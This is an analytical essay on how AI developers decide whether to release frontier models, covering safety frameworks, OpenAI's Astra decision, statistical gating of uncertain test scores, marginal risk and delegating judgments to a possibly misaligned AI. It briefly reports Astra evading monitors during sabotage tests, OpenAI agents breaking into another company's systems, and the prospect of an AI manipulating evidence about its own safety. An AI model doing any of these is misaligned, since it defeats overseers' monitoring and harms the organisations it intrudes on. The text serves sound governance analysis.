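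## Deciding whether to release a model

A request filter may make a million decisions a day, while a developer decides whether to release a model perhaps ten or twenty times a year. The break-even probability still applies to each release, so the developer should hold a model back or add safeguards when the chance of serious harm exceeds it. But the developer can't estimate that chance by comparing cases on either side of a threshold, because there are so few releases, each model differs from the last, and the harms that matter most may never have happened before.

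### What crossing a threshold triggers

The main US developers publish policies that define dangerous capabilities and set out what the developer will do when a model has them. Examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| Developer and level | Example of the capability | What it triggers |
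|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons | Safeguards against misuse before external release, and tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |
| Google, critical capability level | Helps with cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case and a review of the remaining risk before external release |
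| Anthropic, weapons | Significantly helps people with an undergraduate science degree make weapons that could kill on a catastrophic scale | Classifiers, access controls, jailbreak testing and tighter security |
| Anthropic, automated research | Could replace all of its researchers and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI doubles the rate of AI progress | Monitoring of all critical AI development, security research and outside review |

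Crossing a threshold usually triggers safeguards instead of a ban. When Anthropic released Fable 5 with a broad biology filter, for example, the realistic alternatives were a narrower filter or a delay. An evaluator therefore has to compare releasing a model with one set of safeguards to releasing it later or with different safeguards.

Anthropic's first policy was stricter about delay than its current one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one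 soon, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in the model, which was still in development (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company paused any work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Acting before a danger is confirmed makes sense if missing it would be much worse than a delay.

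The precautions were expensive and delayed training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The company had also stopped some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Not all of this was due to the threshold, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

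By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known vulnerabilities into attacks, which shows only that its ability was at or above the top of the test's scale. OpenAI also worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent vulnerabilities. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. The threshold refers to "many" such systems, so the conclusion still required judgment.

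OpenAI released the model two days later. Its 2025 framework calls for a halt in development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on August 18 it still described an update as future work. It had set new controls for Astra by then, so whether it followed its own rule depends on whether those controls count as the Critical standard.

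OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was harder to monitor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. None of the announcements estimates the remaining chance of severe harm or the value of releasing the model sooner, so outsiders can't check the decision against a break-even probability.

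### Why regression discontinuity can't help

Regression discontinuity needs a recorded score, a fixed threshold and many cases on both sides. Release decisions often lack all three. OpenAI combines test results with "holistic judgment", and Google can base its alert thresholds partly on expert assessments, so there may be no single score to analyse.

Borderline cases are also scarce. If three developers each release 15 models a year and one in 15 is close to a release threshold, there are three borderline cases a year. Collecting even ten of them would take more than three years, by which time the models, safeguards and attackers would all have changed. The worst harms are too rare to measure by counting, as they were even for a filter with millions of requests.

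Finally, the developer usually runs the tests, knows where the gate is and gains from a release. It could stop testing once a model scores just under the gate. It could do this without cheating, since there are many reasonable ways to prompt a model and some produce lower scores. Models just below the gate might then be no safer than those just above it.

### A score of 47 and a gate at 50

Developers can still use marginal reasoning to decide how to treat an uncertain test result. Suppose a company wants to hold back any model whose true capability is 50 or more on some scale. The test's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and a model scores 47. If the company had no prior reason to expect one value over another (a flat prior), then

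$$P(\text{true value} \ge 50) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{50 - 47}{5}\right) = 1 - \Phi(0.6) \approx 27\%$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean.

If wrongly releasing a model is ten times as bad as wrongly holding one back, the company should hold a model back whenever the chance that it is over the line exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. It should therefore hold this model back, even though it scored below 50. The chance falls to 1/11 at 1.34 standard deviations below 50, so the company should hold back models that score above about 43.

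The right score depends on the quality of the test and on the stakes.

| Situation | Gate should act from | Decision for a model scoring 47 |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 43.3 | Hold back |
| Average of four independent tests | 46.7 | Hold back |
| Average of nine independent tests | 47.8 | Release |
| One test that understates capability by 3 points on average | 40.3 | Hold back |
| One test, with wrongful release 1,000 times as costly | 34.5 | Hold back |

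Repeating a test averages out only the errors that differ from one attempt to the next. If the testers never discover the best way to prompt the model, every repeat will understate its ability. If half of the variance comes from errors that all the tests share, the standard deviation can't fall below about 3.5, and the company should hold back a model that averages 47 no matter how many times it repeats the test. OpenAI therefore treats the capability it measures as a lower bound.

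Expert estimates can also change the decision. Suppose experts who know how the company trained the model expect a true value of 40, with a standard deviation of 5. Combining their estimate with the test result gives 43.5 and a 3% chance that the true value is over the line, so the company should release the model. If the experts instead expect 55, the combined estimate is 51 and the chance is 61%. The company should therefore record the experts' estimates before anyone sees the test result.

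A company with no buffer still makes a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. If it acts only from a score of 50, it will release models that have almost a 50% chance of being over the threshold, which makes sense only if wrongly releasing a model is as bad as wrongly holding one back. Anthropic originally used a sixfold buffer but dropped it in 2024 because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to show how large a buffer should be. It instead required an argument that the model was far enough from the threshold. Google still uses a safety buffer, partly because a model may improve between assessments.

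The example simplifies by treating 50 as a sharp threshold for harm. If harm instead rises gradually with capability, releasing a model with a true value of 51 is only slightly worse than releasing one at 49, and the company should average the expected harm over all the values the model might have.

People may also disagree about where the line is. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026, and says it has been difficult to define. Under the July version, a steady rate of AI progress doesn't cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.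 These views are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

### Bounds and releases in stages

Experts may be able to give only a range for the risk. Suppose that releasing a model now instead of in three months would gain 500 units of value, and that a catastrophe would lose 10 million. The release is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a catastrophe by less than 1 in 20,000. If the experts' estimates of that increase run from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is between 10 and 1,000 units, which could be less or more than the gain. A safeguard that reliably cut the risk tenfold would make the release worthwhile across the whole range, because the expected loss would be at most 100 units. The company would need good evidence that the safeguard works, but it wouldn't need a more precise estimate of the risk.

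A company can also release a model in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to get access within days. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cybersecurity uses for a small group of testers.

Releasing a model in stages is good for finding common problems, such as safeguards that interrupt legitimate work, but it reveals much less about rare ones. If 10,000 early users cause no serious incident, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 users would cause one. That rate would still allow up to about 30,000 incidents among 100 million users. Early users are also likely to be more trustworthy than later ones, and a stage of a few days leaves little time to plan an attack.

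Companies could learn more by offering early access in random order. If a random half of the eligible organisations got the model a month before the rest, the company could compare how many vulnerabilities each half fixed or how many security breaches each suffered. That would measure some of the benefits and common harms of the release, though only for organisations the company was willing to trust first. Releasing a model in stages also lets a company withdraw it, provided the company hosts the model itself and people can't yet download the weights.

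### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use a model's training compute as a rough substitute for its capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models that used more than 10²⁶. A developer can plan its training compute precisely, so it could easily stay just under a limit to avoid the extra duties.

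It is an open question whether developers do this, and there seems to be no good published test. The obvious approach is to look for an excess of models just below the limit, as the McCrary test does with people's scores, but there are few models to count. If models were equally likely to fall on either side, at least six out of eight would land below the limit about 14% of the time by chance, and at least nine out of ten about 1% of the time. A small sample can therefore reveal only extreme avoidance.

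Even nine out of ten might have an innocent explanation, because small models are more common than large ones. Developers also often keep their training compute secret, and an outside estimate that is wrong by a factor of two could put a model on the wrong side of the limit. Better evidence would be a change in the distribution after a law was passed, or internal documents in which a developer said it stopped because of the limit.

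If developers avoid the limits, nobody can measure the effect of the legal duties by comparing incidents among models just above and just below those limits.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other available models. Unlike the marginal effect, it doesn't depend on how close the model is to a threshold. A model far above a capability threshold can have a low marginal risk if several equally capable models are already public. The marginal risk can be high even for a model that barely reaches the threshold, if no other available model comes close.

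Capability thresholds mostly don't depend on rivals' current models. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares a model with a world that has only the best models of 2023. These fixed baselines keep a threshold from rising each time someone releases a better model. Rivals' current models matter later, when the developer decides which safeguards a model over the threshold needs.

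Displacement is again the argument for considering marginal risk, since holding a model back prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

The main objection is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose six developers each release five models a year, and each release raises the expected harm from AI by 2%. Every developer can truthfully say that its latest model added little. But expected harm rises by 81% after one year, and after three years it is almost six times its starting level. A rule that limits only the increase from each release doesn't limit the total. A developer could also comply by splitting one large advance into several small ones.

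Counting only marginal risks can also leave most of the harm unattributed. Suppose two similar models would each cause 100 units of expected harm on their own. Together they would cause 110, because most attackers need only one. Each model therefore adds only 10 units once the other is available. If each brings 30 units of benefit, both developers can justify releasing their models, but the two releases together bring 60 units of benefit and 110 of harm, a net loss of 50.

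Each developer is right that holding back alone would give up 30 units of benefit to prevent 10 units of harm. But each wrongly treats the other's decision as fixed, when the two could agree to hold back or a government could require it. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide to a single release when a developer can't influence its rivals, but a poor basis for an industry-wide rule.

### Relaxing safeguards because of rivals

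All three frameworks let a developer take its rivals' models into account, under different conditions.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. If two companies both followed the last condition, neither could undercut the other. But if a third company had very weak safeguards, both could lower theirs until they were only slightly more protective.

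Google includes rivals' models in its ordinary assessment of misuse risk. If a public model from another company has similar capabilities and weaker safeguards, Google considers its own release less likely to add to the risk. This is one factor among several, and Google doesn't attach the special conditions that OpenAI sets. Google doesn't list rivals' models as a factor when judging deployment safeguards against misalignment or automated AI research, perhaps because a rival's unsafe model doesn't make Google's own model less likely to escape control.

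Anthropic allows arguments from marginal risk when industry-wide risk is high. When it uses one, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, explain how they affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. That would make growth in the total risk easier to see, but it doesn't limit how large the total can become.

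Competitors can also lead Anthropic to do more. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay its own highly capable models until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

### Relying on an AI that may be misaligned

AI systems already take part in these assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Anthropic warns in its policy that a sufficiently capable AI might manipulate the evidence about its own safety, so developers need to decide which judgments to entrust to it.

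*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a general version of this problem. A designer must decide whom to treat, and each treatment gains one unit if it helps the person and loses one if it harms them. The designer knows how often treatment helps in each group, so they would treat everyone in groups where it helps more than half the time. An AI could pick the right individuals, but it might be misaligned and pick the wrong ones. The designer can protect against this by fixing how many people in each group get treatment and restricting what the AI knows about them.

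Fudenberg and Liang find that a designer who worries a great deal about the worst case should rely on the AI only in groups whose success rate is close to the treatment threshold of one half. A designer who worries less should also rely on it in groups further from the threshold on both sides.

For example, suppose the payoffs are the same and treatment helps 45% of one group. The AI can identify people whom treatment will certainly help, but it can't identify anyone with less than a 40% chance of benefiting. The designer lets the AI choose 8.3 of every 100 people for treatment. An aligned AI chooses only people who benefit and gains 8.3 units. The worst a misaligned AI can do is choose people with a 40% chance, which loses an average of 0.2 units each, or 1.7 in total, so the possible gain is five times the possible loss.

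In a group where treatment helps only 10% of people, the AI can't use its information to hide bad choices as well. If the lowest chance of benefit it can identify is 5%, the designer could let it choose 5.3 people in every 100 for treatment, for a gain of 5.3 units if it is aligned and a loss of 4.7 if it isn't. A cautious designer would treat nobody in this group.

For a monitor, this suggests letting an AI reviewer decide borderline alerts before trusting it to dismiss those that look clearly dangerous. The result doesn't carry over easily to release decisions. It assumes that a wrong treatment loses exactly as much as a right one gains, whereas wrongly releasing a model could be thousands of times worse than wrongly delaying it. The designer also limits the damage by fixing how many people in each group the AI can treat, but such a quota offers little protection when there is only one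 model to release.
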